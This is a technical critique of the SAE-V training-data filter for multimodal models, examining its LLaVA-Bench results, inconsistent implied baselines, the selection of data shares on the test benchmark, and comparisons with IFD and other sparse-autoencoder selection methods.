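LLaVA-Bench is the only benchmark in these experiments. Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, with GPT-4 as the judge. The tested model answers a question about a picture, and GPT-4 answers the same question from only a written description of the picture. GPT-4 then reads the description and both answers, and gives each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The final score is the tested model's marks as a percentage of the marks for GPT-4's answers.

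Scores can therefore exceed 100. If the model's answers average 8.4 and GPT-4's average 8.0, the score is 105. A score above 100 means the judge rated the model's answers higher on average than those of GPT-4, which could not see the picture. The model's answers may still contain errors.

The benchmark is also small, with 150 questions in its two parts. Lou and colleagues do not say whether they used both parts or which model was the judge. If the marks for individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 around an average of 8, the average over 150 questions has a standard error of about 0.16, or 2 points on the final scale. With the 60 questions of the smaller part, the standard error would be about 3 points.

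If the filters select longer answers, DPO may make the model write more. Because the judge rewards detail, it could then give higher marks even if the model had not become better at understanding pictures.

### The reported scores

The table shows the four results that Lou and colleagues give as exact numbers. The last column shows the implied full-data score, calculated by dividing each score by the stated percentage.

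| Model and dataset | Filter | Data kept | Score | Stated percentage of full-data score | Implied full-data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, Align-Anything | Cosine | 20% | 104.20 | 108% | 96.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Align-Anything | Co-occurrence | 50% | 108.17 | 115% | 94.1 |
| Chameleon, Align-Anything | Cosine | 70% | 52.13 | 120% | 43.4 |
| Chameleon, RLAIF-V | Cosine | 10% | 54.23 | 125% | 43.4 |

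The two LLaVA-NeXT results should imply the same full-data score, because the full dataset is the same whichever filter is used. They imply different scores, even allowing for rounding. A reported 108% could be anything from 107.5% to 108.5%, which puts the full-data score between 96.0 and 96.9, while a reported 115% puts it between 93.7 and 94.5.

Lou and colleagues may have trained a separate full-data model for each filter, and the two scores may have differed by chance. The gap of about 2.4 points would then roughly show how much scores vary between runs on identical data. Using 96.5 as the baseline for both results would lower the co-occurrence result from 115% to 112%, while using 94.1 would raise the cosine result from 108% to 111%.

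The Chameleon results, by contrast, imply nearly the same full-data score for two different datasets, which is odd. This may be a coincidence, or both percentages may be relative to the same baseline. If that baseline came from training on Align-Anything, the 125% would compare a model trained on a tenth of RLAIF-V with one trained on a different dataset.

Of the four results, only the RLAIF-V one fits the headline claim. On LLaVA-NeXT, the cosine filter reached 108%, and the co-occurrence filter used exactly half of the data. The Chameleon result required 70% of Align-Anything. In their lay summary for the conference, Lou and colleagues write that the best quarter of the data gave better performance than all of it. This claim is more modest, but none of the four results used a quarter of the data.

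### The best scores and the lead over random selection

The best share of the data to keep varied from 10% to 70%, and Lou and colleagues identified it from the LLaVA-Bench scores themselves. It would be fairer to choose the share using one set of questions and report the score on another. A developer with a new dataset would also not know in advance how much to keep. Trying every share from 10% to 90%, in steps of ten percentage points, would take four and a half times as much training as one run on the full dataset, which could be more than the filter saves.

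Picking the best of many runs also exaggerates the gain. Suppose Lou and colleagues tested three filters at nine shares of the data each, and all 27 models were equally good. If the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best model would still score about 4 points above the average. The two LLaVA-NeXT results are about 8 and 14 points above their implied full-data scores, so chance variation of this size would not explain them. But the first version of the paper has no repeated runs or error bars to show how large the variation is.

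The lead over random selection is stronger evidence because it does not depend on finding the best share of the data to keep. On LLaVA-NeXT, the cosine filter beat random selection at every share tested. If there were nine shares and each comparison were a coin toss, the probability of winning all nine would be 1 in 512. The real probability of winning them all by chance is higher because the selections overlap. The top 20% includes the top 10%, so a lucky choice at the top of the ranking also helps at larger shares.

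The lead was less consistent on Chameleon. With Align-Anything, both the cosine and co-occurrence filters did better than random selection at almost every share, but at small shares the differences were minimal and the score depended mostly on the amount of data. The largest lead came between 50% and 70% of the data. With RLAIF-V, the cosine filter did best with only 10% of the data. Lou and colleagues do not explain why the same filter and model need so much of one dataset and so little of the other.

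The highest LLaVA-NeXT score came from the co-occurrence filter, which does not use cross-modal weights. Even the L0 filter, which only counts active features, generally beat random selection, so the weights may add little. Training on the longest examples in the dataset would show how much of the lead could come from length alone.

### The correlation between features and scores

Lou and colleagues also tested whether a model's features were related to its performance. For each trained model, they averaged the nonzero cross-modal weights. The correlation between this average and the LLaVA-Bench score was 0.84, which means a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores.

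This doesn't show that a closer match between text and image features causes better answers. The models differ in the amount and type of data they trained on, and either could affect both measures separately. DPO might make the answers more detailed, which would raise the score, and also shift all hidden states in a common direction, which would raise their cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8, although the difference between them hasn't changed.

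It is also unclear whether Lou and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each model. If they reused the original one, it may fit some of the trained models better than others. To test directly whether higher similarity causes better answers, one could keep the data the same and add a term to the training loss that raises the similarity.

### Comparison with another filter

The only other filter in the experiments is Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which Ming Li and colleagues introduced for text data in 2023. It measures how much an instruction helps a model to predict the answer:

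IFD = loss on the answer with the instruction / loss on the answer alone

If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.0 with it, IFD is 0.5. If the loss with the instruction is 1.8 instead, IFD is 0.9. The filter favours the second example because the instruction helps the model less there, so the model has more to learn from that example.

Lou and colleagues adapted IFD to multimodal data and compared it with the cosine filter. The two performed similarly, though IFD peaked slightly higher. So a filter can do about as well as the cosine filter without measuring whether text and images activate the same features. The comparison does not include the co-occurrence filter, which had the highest score on LLaVA-NeXT.

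Lou and colleagues argue that SAE-V is still more efficient because IFD requires an additional model. But SAE-V requires an autoencoder, which they trained on eight A800 GPUs for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens in total. IFD may also need less compute than their comparison suggests. Swift and Psounis (2026) note in *Follow the Features* that earlier research on text data found that GPT-2, a small model, could calculate IFD scores and select good training data for much larger models.

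Filtering could quickly save more compute than training the autoencoder uses, if the developer already knew what share of the data to keep. A full DPO run processes 36,000 examples three times, with two answers each, or 216,000 sequences. At 1,000 tokens per sequence, that is 216 million tokens, and each takes more compute than a token in autoencoder training because DPO updates the language model itself. One autoencoder can also filter many datasets for the same model, and developers who use LLaVA-NeXT or Chameleon can start from the autoencoders that Lou and colleagues have released.

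IFD is a limited comparison. Lou and colleagues chose it because they knew of no widely recognised filter for multimodal data. However, *Mastering Collaborative Multi-modal Data Selection* (2025) compares about a dozen ways to select instruction data for a LLaVA model, including the multimodal methods Self-Filter, TIVE and COINCIDE and a simple length-based baseline. Those methods would need some changes to work with preference data, but IFD needed adapting too.

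### Other data selection with sparse autoencoders

Several other groups have used sparse autoencoders to select training data. Their experiments test the general idea but do not replicate SAE-V, because they use different models and kinds of training.

The closest in purpose is the method of Swift and Psounis, which selects text examples for instruction tuning, where a model learns from sample answers rather than from preferences. It first ranks the features by their importance in the whole dataset:

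importance = (average activation × length of the feature's vector) / entropy of its non-zero activations

Entropy is higher when a feature's activations vary more, so the formula gives higher scores to features that are strong, common and steady. The method then selects the examples that express the top features most strongly. To add diversity, it replaces some of the top features with randomly chosen ones. The main experiments use only five features, one of them chosen at random.

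Swift and Psounis selected 100 examples from each of two datasets and averaged the results over three seeds. They limited every example to 256 tokens so that no method could benefit from choosing longer ones. They compared their method with GRAPE, which favours examples close to what the model would already write, and S2L, which tracks how a smaller model's loss on each example changes during training. In the table, "judged" is the score from a language model that compared answers to 300 prompts, and "benchmarks" is the average score on standard tests.

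| Training data | Qwen 3 8B, judged | Qwen 3 8B, benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, judged | Llama 3.1 8B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 12.16 | 42.58 | 0.31 | 26.85 |
| 100 random examples | 12.00 | 40.80 | 0.00 | 24.13 |
| 100 from GRAPE | 15.60 | 41.10 | 0.28 | 23.85 |
| 100 from S2L | 14.77 | 41.07 | 0.55 | 23.99 |
| 100 from *Follow the Features* | 13.66 | 41.17 | 0.95 | 23.70 |

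The autoencoder method beat the full dataset on the judged score for both models, but the full dataset did better on the standard tests. SAE-V could have a similar trade-off, since it was tested only on LLaVA-Bench, which also relies on a judge. On Llama, the autoencoder method's judged score was only 0.95%, or about three wins in 300. On Qwen, both methods without an autoencoder got higher judged scores than it did.

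Swift and Psounis also found that the same four features ranked highest for both datasets. The ranking may therefore mostly reflect features common to many kinds of text, rather than what makes each dataset useful.

In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) select new examples before each pass through the data. They mainly train image classifiers, and they apply a sparse autoencoder to features from CLIP. Like SAE-V's cosine filter, one part of their score adds up weights for the active features. But it counts only common features, and each weight is 1 divided by the number of image classes in which the feature appears, so features found in fewer classes count more.

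As training continues, Zhou and colleagues' method gives more weight to rare features and lowers the scores of examples it has already used often. They report that it matches or beats the accuracy of training on all the data, at more than twice the speed. SAE-V chooses its examples only once, so a low-ranked example is never added later.

SAE-V also scores each example separately, so its top 20% could contain many similar pictures and questions. *Matched Data, Better Models* addresses this by choosing a group of examples whose overall mix of features matches that of a target dataset. On DataComp-medium, a benchmark for selecting image-text pairs, it had the best results of any method that doesn't use external models, both on ImageNet and on average across 38 tasks. On the full benchmark, where methods may use external models, it came within 1% of the best result.
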